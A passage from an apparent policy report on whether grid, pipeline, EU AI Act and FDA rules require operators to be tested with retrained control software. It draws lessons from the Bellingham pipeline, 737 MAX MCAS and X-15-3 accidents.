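The investigators named five causes. A contractor had damaged the pipe in 1994, and Olympic had misjudged the inspection results that pointed to the damage. Olympic had also not tested Bayview's safety devices under realistic conditions, had not dealt with the repeated valve closures, and did database work on a system that was running the pipeline. If the computers had kept responding, the operator could probably have prevented the surge. The evidence that the database work caused the computer failure is circumstantial, since nobody could reproduce it. The main evidence is that the trouble began minutes after the colleague added the records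 and ended after the supervisor deleted them.

A mechanic had repeatedly tested the pilot of a relief valve at Bayview, the small mechanism that triggers the valve, and reported that it worked each time. When investigators tested the whole valve after the accident, it stayed shut at almost 800 pounds per square inch, although it was set to open at 650. An owner who tests a retrained policy without its operators could make a similar mistake by testing only part of the system.

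The NTSB recommended that federal regulators advise pipeline companies to test SCADA changes on a separate workstation first, to make sure the changes are free of errors and create no problems for operators. The recommendation predates today's federal control-room rules for pipelines.

### A function that grew during development

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affects how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

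Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors showed both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to produce the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty airflow sensor could now trigger MCAS. If the pilot corrected the stabilizer with the switches on the control column, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

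Airline pilots had learned on the previous 737 and never flew the earlier version of MCAS, so the revised MCAS was not an update to software they already used. On the previous 737, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer from pushing the nose down automatically. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active. The column looked and felt the same, but pulling back, a reflex that had been correct for years, no longer stopped the stabilizer when MCAS was active.

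The FAA, the US aviation regulator, decided that pilots who already flew the 737 could qualify on the MAX with computer-based lessons and no simulator session. This was the second-lowest of aviation's five levels of training for differences between aircraft. The FAA group responsible for pilot training based the decision on an outdated description of MCAS, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the change to MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

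Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In the simulator, its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause this. On a real flight, the failed sensor would also set off a stall warning and make the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with these other problems while responding to MCAS.

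In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, but after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea. The previous night, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. Surviving the failure therefore depended on how quickly a crew made sense of what they saw.

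Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how to respond. In March 2019 the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX switched off the stabilizer motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. The written warning gave the second crew the right first step, but no practice in carrying it out in a fast, noisy emergency.

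The FAA set up an international panel to review its certification of the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, as Reuters reported. Boeing had not consistently updated its safety analyses as MCAS changed, or identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel added that Boeing employees doing certification work had faced "undue pressures".

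These findings concern certification and do not fully explain the crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and gaps in maintenance records. But the panel's criticism applies directly to retraining. Each change to MCAS had an engineering reason, and the people who assessed its parts could each have found theirs acceptable. Only someone who looked at the final version as a whole could see the combined effect on a crew.

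The FAA's review of the redesigned 737 MAX (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the plane again.

### A controller that adjusted itself in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. NASA and the US Air Force built three and made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. All three had a system that steadied the aircraft by moving its control surfaces. A number called the gain determined how strongly the system reacted. In a hypothetical example, if the aircraft pitched 2 degrees per second too fast, the system would move the tail surfaces by 1 degree with a gain of 0.5, but by only 0.2 degrees with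 a gain of 0.1.

On two of the aircraft the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted them continuously during flight. It needed high gains in the thin air at the top of a flight, where the control surfaces have little effect, and lower ones as the air thickened. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the signal that drove the adjustment as

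$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}.$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's command to a control surface, and $G_f$ is a filter that picks out oscillations of about one every two seconds, the frequency at which the aircraft tended to become unstable. The threshold $k_{set}$ is the acceptable amount of oscillation. If $y$ is positive, the controller lowers the gain. Otherwise it raises the gain, which keeps the gain about as high as stability allows.

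Of the three cases, the MH-96 comes closest to learning in service, but it changed only one gain for each direction of motion, by a rule the engineers had written.

Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s. Engineers had connected its real controller to a full flight simulator, and the controller had passed a series of acceptance flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller's main advantage was that the aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way in very different conditions. That consistency could also hide faults from pilots, who generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the controller adjusted its gains to compensate.

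The pilot's commands could also make the controller lower its gains at the wrong moment, so flying the aircraft changed the controller. Engineers also knew that near maximum gain the system tended to fall into a limit cycle, a steady oscillation that does not die out. Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when they switched to the left-hand stick, which fired small rockets to turn the aircraft in thin air.

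On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 on its 65th flight. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment on the wing began disturbing the aircraft's systems, and it continued for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and, later, the loss of two of the dampers that steadied the aircraft. Ground control kept telling him that he was on course and looking good, while the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. He took direct control of the rockets but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. The aircraft went into a spin, which he stopped. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they would go. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

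The official accident board concluded that Adams had probably misread his main instrument, which could show either roll or yaw error on the same pointer, and had turned the aircraft the wrong way. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, used the same evidence but put more weight on what happened before he took direct control. In their account, managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment that arced, because nobody considered it critical to flight. The cockpit displays and ground control then failed to alert Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. They think disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

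Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft to see whether the controller itself could account for the loss. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and went into a spin. The failure had made the aircraft behave so differently from the one the controller was designed for that adjusting the gains could not compensate. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) also reports that oscillations in the simulation kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

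When the researchers replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller designed with a mathematical guarantee of stability, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They conclude that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. The simulation does not support so broad a conclusion, because the 80 percent figure is an assumption and the model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the drift or Adams's recovery from the spin. A simple feedback loop, rather than a pilot, steered the simulated aircraft along its planned path. The result is good evidence that better adaptation could have handled a damaged control surface, but it does not show how Adams would have responded to misleading instruments and reassuring messages from the ground.

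X-15-3 was still the only aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control to have been lost with its crew, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). One loss is weak evidence about whether adaptive control was more dangerous than the alternative. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if every flight had carried the same risk, the only fatal accident would have had about a 33 percent chance of happening to that aircraft. NASA has since borrowed ideas from the design for the adaptive controller of its Space Launch System rocket.

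### From three accidents to a retrained controller

These three accidents cannot show how often a change to control software leads to an accident, because nobody investigates the updates that go well and we have no count of them. Other pipeline companies may have edited live databases for years without trouble, and aircraft makers routinely revise flight software. Fixing the software problem alone would also not have made any of the three systems safe, since the pipe at Bellingham was already damaged, the Lion Air jet had a faulty sensor and the X-15 carried an untested experiment.

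None of these controllers was a neural network, so the comparison with retraining is less direct. Boeing could have described the increase in MCAS's authority with two numbers in a training manual, and the MH-96's rule for adjusting its gains fits on one line. Retraining a neural network may change thousands of responses, with no equally short description to give a crew. However, a company that retrains offline can test the new version in thousands of simulated situations before anyone depends on it, whereas Olympic made its change directly on the system in use.

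Both accidents are relevant to retrained controllers because the operators' existing skills failed them. The Bellingham operator chose the standard remedy for rising pressure, which would probably have worked on any other day. The Lion Air captain kept correcting the stabilizer, as a 737 pilot should, but the software kept undoing his corrections. Even a careful, well-trained operator could have been caught out in either case. A crew validated with an earlier version of a voltage controller could likewise respond in a way that suited that version but no longer fits the situation.

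In each case, someone else had useful information before the operator did. The database errors at Bellingham appeared about nine minutes before the pump command failed. Boeing's engineers knew they had expanded MCAS, and ground control could see that the X-15's data had become erratic. With a retrained policy, if the engineers compared only average scores, there may be no one who has such information before the operator does.

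## What do grid and pipeline rules require when control software changes?

None of the main rules for North American grids, US pipelines or energy supply in the European Union clearly requires a company to test its crews together with a retrained controller. Some requirements apply when an operator's task changes, and others when software, equipment or displays change. Retraining may trigger neither, because the description of the operator's task stays the same and the new policy file may not count as new software.

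### Grid operators and their task lists

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they bind US companies, and it approved the training standard PER-005-2 in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

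NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard requires a company that runs a transmission grid to list the tasks its operators perform in real time to keep the grid reliable. The company must choose the tasks by its own documented method, review the list every calendar year and base its training on the list. It must also check at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. If it adds or modifies a task, it has six months to check its operators on that task.

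In the earlier grid example, the second version of the voltage controller acts at 0.98 of nominal voltage instead of 0.96. The company's list might describe the operators' task as "monitor voltage and take manual control if the automatic controller fails". That description fits both versions, so the company could install the update without checking its operators. Another company might write that operators take control if the controller has not acted by the time voltage falls to 0.96. That company would have to change the number to 0.98, which would start the six-month period. A company with a vague list therefore has less to do than one with a precise list.

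Six months is also a long time for a controller that changes monthly, because the company would be installing version 8 by the deadline for checking operators on version 2.

For this check, NERC accepts a supervisor's check sheet or learning assessment results as evidence, so an operator could pass just by stating correctly when version 2 acts. That would not show whether a crew busy with something else would notice that the controller had failed to act.

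Companies responsible for certain critical grid limits must also give their operators emergency training on a simulator, or on other technology that "replicates the operational behavior" of the grid. A controller that makes a decision every 30 seconds is part of how the grid behaves, so a company would have good reason to load the current version into its simulator. But the standard does not mention controller versions and sets no minimum hours or pass mark for this training.

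PER-005-2 could have dealt with automation more directly. None of its six requirements mentions it. According to FERC, the task force that investigated the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT staff in recognizing and responding to "abnormal automation system activity".

### What counts as a software change on the grid

NERC's current standard for configuration changes, CIP-010-4, is a cybersecurity rule. It requires a company to keep a baseline, which is a record of what runs on the computer systems that matter most to the grid. *A Tale of Two Baselines*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, lists operating systems and firmware as part of the baseline. The baseline also includes installed applications with their versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches.

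When a change departs from the baseline, the company must authorize it, check that it has not weakened the required security controls, and update the record within 30 days. For the systems with the highest potential impact on the grid, the company must also test the change first, where technically feasible. All of these checks concern security, so an update that made the controller wait ten minutes longer before acting could pass them.

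The standard doesn't specify whether a retrained policy departs from the baseline. If the company records the policy as custom software, each monthly version is a change. If it records only the program that runs the policy, it can treat the learned numbers as data, like a table of settings, and the baseline stays the same across versions.

Even if a company records every policy, its baseline could always be one version behind when a new version arrives every 30 days, because the company has 30 days to update the record. For the highest-impact systems, the standard also requires a check for baseline changes at least every 35 days. A supplier's update could arrive just after one check and be replaced before the next, so the company might never record a version its crews had worked with for a month.

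In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved a successor to this standard, CIP-010-5, along with ten other revised cybersecurity standards. The revision broadens change management beyond fixed baselines, mainly to accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers that can move between servers. Based on the 24-month transition in NERC's plan, it becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, though companies can adopt it earlier. FERC's reasons for approving it concern security and flexibility and don't address how operators respond to new control behaviour.

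The revised standards also let a company substitute another safeguard when a system cannot meet a requirement. NERC gives the example of a "black box" device whose owner can configure very little, and a supplier could well deliver an AI controller that way. FERC was concerned that companies could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to develop criteria and mandatory reporting.

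A separate standard, CIP-015-1, does use a baseline of behaviour, but it covers computer network traffic and helps a company spot intruders by looking for unusual activity. If a retrained voltage controller sent its usual commands to the usual devices, but ten minutes earlier than before, the traffic might look normal.

NERC published a white paper on the subject in 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. White papers can influence what companies do, but unlike NERC's reliability standards, they impose no duties. NERC's more recent work also covers AI as a source of demand. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes voluntary guidance that a NERC working group published in May 2026 on data centers and other large users, whose demand can drop or oscillate suddenly. Such sudden changes are a serious problem for control rooms, but retraining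 control-room software is a separate issue.

### Pipeline control rooms

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issued its control-room rules in *Pipeline Safety* (2009), ten years after the Bellingham accident. Section 192.631 of the federal pipeline regulations covers gas, and section 195.446 covers hazardous liquids such as gasoline. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* lists the same ten headings for both. The regulations call the person at the desk a "controller" and the company an "operator". In this report, the controller is the software and the operators are the people supervising it.

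Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a learned controller to set pump speeds on a gasoline pipeline and retrains it monthly. The version its crews validated slows the upstream pumps when pressure reaches 900 pounds per square inch, and the limit is 1,100. Engineers then put more weight on keeping the flow steady, and the new version doesn't slow the pumps until 1,000. If the controller failed while pressure was rising by 20 pounds per square inch a minute, the failure would become apparent ten minutes before pressure reached the limit with the old version, but only five minutes before with the new one.

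Section 195.446 of the eCFR, *Control room management*, current to August 2026, requires a pipeline company to check displays against field equipment point by point, for example by confirming that the pressure on the screen matches the reading from the right sensor. The duty applies when the company adds or moves equipment, or makes other changes to equipment or displays that affect safety. Retraining the control software does none of these things, so it doesn't trigger the check. If the company ran the check anyway, the update would pass because the screen would still show the correct pressure.

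API RP 1165, an industry standard on display design, applies whenever a pipeline company adds, expands or replaces a SCADA system. Installing the first AI controller might count as an expansion, but later replacing its policy with a retrained one probably would not.

The rule on managing change comes closer, because it requires the company to ensure that changes "that could affect control room operations" are coordinated with control-room personnel. A retrained control policy that acts later than before fits that description well. But the steps the rule lists are narrower. They include following the relevant section of API RP 1168, an industry standard on control-room management, and coordinating physical changes to equipment or configuration. Field staff must contact the control room when they make changes that affect it. The gas rule also requires companies to seek the control room's participation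 before making significant changes to a pipeline's hydraulics or configuration.

A company that followed the rule's broad wording would tell the crew about the new pump policy before installing it, which is more than the NERC standards clearly require. But a company could instead argue that the listed steps are its whole duty and that nobody had made a physical change. If nobody warned the crew, as happened at Bellingham, the rule would at least give them grounds to object. The NTSB had recommended testing software changes on a separate system first, but the section's own text does not require this.

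#### Alarms and training

The pump update could also change what an alarm means. Suppose a high-pressure alarm sounds at 950. The validated version acted at 900, so pressure seldom reached 950 unless something was wrong with the controller. The new version lets pressure pass 950 in normal operation, so the alarm sounds three times in every 12-hour shift. Operators could learn to dismiss it, as Olympic's operators learned to treat a closed valve at Bayview as a nuisance.

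The company must check every month for safety-related points that have produced false alarms, but this alarm is not false, since pressure is above 950. It must also confirm alarm settings at least once a year and whenever it calibrates or changes the associated instruments, but this setting still matches the company's records. In its annual review of operators' workload, the company would find about 2,200 more alarms a year, or six a day, which the crew probably has time to acknowledge.

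One provision could catch the problem by requiring the company's review process to ensure that alarms "are accurate and support safe pipeline operations". An alarm that no longer distinguishes a failed controller from a working one does not support safe operation very well. But a reviewer would have to know when the controller acts in order to notice this, and changing the controller doesn't oblige anyone to carry out the review.

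The company must train its operators to recognize abnormal conditions, using either a computer simulator or a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an event. A tabletop exercise can clarify who does what when a controller fails, but it is a poor test of whether the crew will notice the failure in time, because the instructor has to announce what the screen would show. The company must review its training content at least once each calendar year, with no more than 15 months between reviews. A controller retrained monthly could go through 15 versions in that time. Separate federal rules on worker qualification require companies to tell people about changes that affect their safety tasks, but here too the company must first recognize that the task has changed.

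The pipeline rules also require a yearly test of the communication plan for running the line manually. For a company with an AI controller, this would be useful practice for the period after a handover, but it would not test whether the crew knew when the handover should happen.

### When the EU AI Act would apply

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written for software that learns. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. Most of those requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for energy supply and the Act's other listed uses. For AI that is a product covered by EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, the date is August 2, 2028.

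The voltage controller might not qualify as high-risk. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, determines the intended purpose. Under the Omnibus, AI meant solely for automation or optimizing performance has no safety function, so a provider could describe the voltage controller as a way to reduce line losses. But a controller that failed and let voltage rise too far could damage equipment, which would be a reason to classify it as a safety component whatever its stated purpose.

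The European Commission has drafted guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the authorities have designated the company using it as a critical entity. Software that detects anomalies in grid stability or load distribution would be high-risk, and so would an AI system guarding the perimeter of an electricity site. Demand forecasting would not be high-risk if other systems handle safety, and neither would predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline whose existing safety systems work independently.

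On this reading, AI that monitors a substation's fence could face stricter rules than AI that controls the voltage inside it. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The pump controller on a gasoline pipeline would fall outside this category in any case, because the Act lists the supply of gas but not of oil products.

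The high-risk rules will cover a controller already in service before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining changes a design. A company could install its controller in November 2027, keep the same inputs, network structure and reward, and argue that retraining the policy each month left the design unchanged. If that argument held, after five years its crews would be supervising the sixtieth update of a system that had never gone through the Act's assessment.

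Companies must already take measures to help their staff develop "AI literacy", a general understanding of the AI they work with. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Retraining under the EU rules

If the voltage controller counts as high-risk and goes into service in 2028, its provider must first carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For energy supply, the provider does this without an outside body.

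Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The company using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A human-factors validation would test much of this, but the Act does not require a simulator test to show that a crew can do it.

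Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A voltage controller could create such a loop through normal operation. If it always acts at 0.98, it will rarely encounter voltages of 0.96, and the data it learns from will contain few examples of how to recover from them. The requirement addresses the controller's learning, but crews also learn from what they see, and they would get little experience below 0.98.

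A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Moving the threshold from 0.96 to 0.98 does not alter the intended purpose. Whether it affects compliance depends on how one reads Article 14, on human oversight. A crew that still expects action at 0.96 cannot reliably detect that version 2 has failed, so the change, if unplanned, arguably makes oversight less effective. A provider that looked only at voltage control would find that version 2 performed better and conclude that nothing in its assessment had changed.

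The provider can avoid the question by planning ahead. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after it enters service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. It is debatable whether a policy retrained offline "continues to learn", but the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes, so a monthly release could also be exempt. US regulators approve similar change plans for medical devices, but here the provider assesses its own plan.

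If the plan allows retraining to move the threshold anywhere between 0.96 and 0.98, Version 2 would need no new assessment. The provider must include planned changes in the instructions it gives the company using the system, so the control room could learn the permitted range. But a crew supervising the controller needs to know the current threshold, and they can't tell from the range alone whether to expect 15 minutes' warning or five. The provider could add crew tests to its plan, but the Act does not specifically require them.

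The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and check that they still comply. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. The template could include evidence from operators, such as late or unnecessary takeovers, alongside measurements of the AI's performance.

### The rules compared with nuclear practice

The table compares the duties most likely to apply to a retrained controller.

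| Rules | What starts the duty | What the company must do | When | Must crew and controller be tested together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC PER-005-2 | A new or modified task on the company's list | Check that each operator can perform it | Within six months | No |
| NERC CIP-010-4 | A change to the recorded software configuration | Authorize it, check security controls and update the record | Record updated within 30 days | No |
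| US pipeline control-room rules | A change to equipment or displays, or one that could affect the control room | Check displays against equipment, or coordinate with the control room | When planning or making the change | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk energy systems | A substantial modification | Carry out a new conformity assessment | Before the modified system enters service, from December 2, 2027 | Not explicitly |
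| US nuclear practice | A change that reaches the NRC, could matter to safety and affects people's tasks, timing or workload | Undergo a human-factors review, including ISV where needed | Before the change takes effect, with rare exceptions | Yes, if the review calls for ISV |

Of the five, only nuclear practice has an established test of the crew and the automation together, although an owner's screening could stop a retrained controller from reaching it. The other rules could lead to such a test only if a company chose to read them broadly, by putting the controller's behaviour in its task list, recording each policy as software and using a simulator for the operator checks.

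Grid regulators have a reasonable argument for leaving this choice to the company. NERC's operating standards require companies to keep the grid within its limits, whatever combination of people and software they use. A company can adopt a better controller without waiting for a regulator to review it, but is still responsible if voltage collapses. However, operating results are weak evidence of whether a crew could take over, because crews will never have to take over from most versions of a reliable controller. If the controller fails once in ten years and the company retrains it monthly, the company will go through about 120 versions between failures.

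## Can retraining be approved in advance?

A company that retrains a controller every month cannot wait for a regulator to review each version. It could instead ask the regulator to approve, once, a plan that sets out which later changes it will make and how it will test them. Some medical device makers in the US already do this. Engineers can also add simple, unchanging software that blocks or replaces a controller's actions outside a safe range, and argue that any version operating within these fixed limits is acceptable. Both approaches can control what the software does to the equipment, but it is harder to show that either one covers the operators.

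### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer must normally get authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency reissued this guidance on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but the FDA must accept a plan before the manufacturer can use it.

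A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use.

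The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of each new version. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. If the manufacturer cannot resolve a version's failure, it must record the failure and must not install that version.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together, since one change can affect another.

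The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because an owner who looks back only one month can miss slow drift.

A manufacturer can't relax the criteria when a version fails them, because a change to the plan generally needs its own FDA review. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one could be illegal.

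The FDA will also consider plans for software that installs its own changes, which would include software that learns while in use. In a 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, FDA staff acknowledged that automatic changes add complexity and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries on them.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm system that would be familiar to a control-room operator. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of unstable patients it detects (its sensitivity) stays within a set margin of the original model's.

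In one scenario, the retrained model meets these conditions, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without another application. In a second, retraining produces a model that can predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's approved uses, but the plan didn't include it, so the company must submit a new application.

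The FDA leaves the numbers in this example open. Suppose the original monitor detects 90 of 100 unstable patients and gives 20 false alarms a day, while the retrained one detects 89 and gives eight. With a margin of 2 points, the retrained monitor passes. But those 89 patients could include only 82 of the 90 that the original detected, plus seven that it missed, so the retrained monitor would miss eight patients that the original detected. If all eight had a slow fall in blood pressure, nurses who had learned to rely on the monitor to detect it would now have to notice it themselves.

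The nurses might still do better overall, because people respond more readily to an alarm that is usually right. To find out which effect is larger, the manufacturer would have to watch nurses use the new version.

In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and a clinician enters them. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model for a particular group of patients at particular sites. In the successful scenario, the manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, which is a stronger test than accuracy alone. In the unsuccessful one, the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol because it has to use a different reference standard, which defines a correct answer, so it needs a new application. The FDA is therefore strict about how a manufacturer tests the model. But even an update that follows the plan exactly could give a clinician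 who works at two hospitals different advice for similar patients.

### What the plans ask about users

The guidance's recommendations about users mainly concern keeping them informed. The labelling should state that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how it is used. The manufacturer should explain how it will communicate each change and, where appropriate, train users. An appendix lists further questions, such as how users will see which version produced a result, whether they can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version. A grid company could usefully use all of these ideas. With a version number on the screen, a crew could at least see that the controller had changed since their last shift.

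The FDA's questions include whether testing on stored data is enough or users need to interact with the device, and how "clinical usability" may need to be addressed. The FDA does not specify a number of users, a set of scenarios or a pass mark, and it says that not every question will apply to every device. If a manufacturer argued that stored data was enough and the FDA agreed, each later version could go into use before any user had tried it.

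IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, takes a similar approach. It includes communication with users and training "as needed", and distinguishes a routine release note from advance warning of a major change. It also asks for quantitative and clinically meaningful pass criteria. A criterion for how quickly users notice a failure would qualify, but the forum does not specifically call for one.

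*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a change plan. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly rules out), and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. These criteria apply to the software's answers. That may be reasonable for a diagnostic aid, because a doctor usually has time to consider its result along with other evidence, but an operator supervising a voltage controller may have only minutes to notice that it has failed.

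Repeating a device's original tests after each update will check how people use it only if the original tests did. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse public summaries for the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2025. Only about 10 percent of the summaries described a prospective study, which collects new cases as they arise. The other 90 percent of devices may still have been tested with users, because researchers can also test doctors with an AI on stored scans. But the low figure suggests that manufacturers seldom see how a device performs in everyday care before the FDA authorizes it.

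### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 devices authorized between 2023 and 2025. It found plans for 43, or 5.4 percent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts are higher, though none exceeds one device in six. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and *2025 Year in Review*, from the consultancy Innolitics, reports 30 among 295 clearances in 2025. Those two years total 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have identified devices or plans differently. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports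 references to plans in 12 of 86 authorizations, or 14 percent.

Of the 28 plans in 2024, 15 were for radiology devices, four for neurology and three for anesthesiology. Many of these devices interpret images or other measurements for a clinician, and few resemble a controller that acts every 30 seconds.

Dabek and colleagues also checked which details of the 43 plans are public. The public documents list the planned changes for 90 percent of the plans, describe a protocol for 83 percent and include an impact assessment for 72 percent. For 74 percent, they explain how the manufacturer will notify users. Most of those manufacturers use the labelling or instructions, and a third use messages on the device's interface, so only about one plan in four publicly commits the manufacturer to notifying users through the device itself. The full plans may contain more, since manufacturers can keep confidential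 details out of public documents.

### A change plan for the voltage controller

A grid company could write a similar plan for its voltage controller. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes planned in the original assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

Suppose the plan lets monthly retraining move the voltage at which the controller acts anywhere between 0.97 and 0.98 of nominal. With voltage falling by 0.01 every five minutes, a crew that knew the current setting would have 10 to 15 minutes' warning of a failed controller before voltage reached the lower limit of 0.95. The company could validate its crews with one version at each end of the range. If they coped with both, they would probably cope with a version in between, provided someone told them the voltage at which it acts.

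This works because the plan varies a single number. A retrained policy can also change which generator it uses, how far it moves the voltage, how soon it tries again, and much else. If the plan allowed ten such features to vary, each between two extremes, it would have 1,024 combinations of extremes. The company could test only a few of these with crews, and might miss the ones that confuse people.

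The plan also covers only the changes that its writers anticipated. The EU is considering change plans for medical devices beyond those in the AI Act, but these too would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate their changes at that stage. A grid company would have the same difficulty, because the controller could learn a response from next winter's data that nobody had listed.

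### Learned and learning systems in aviation

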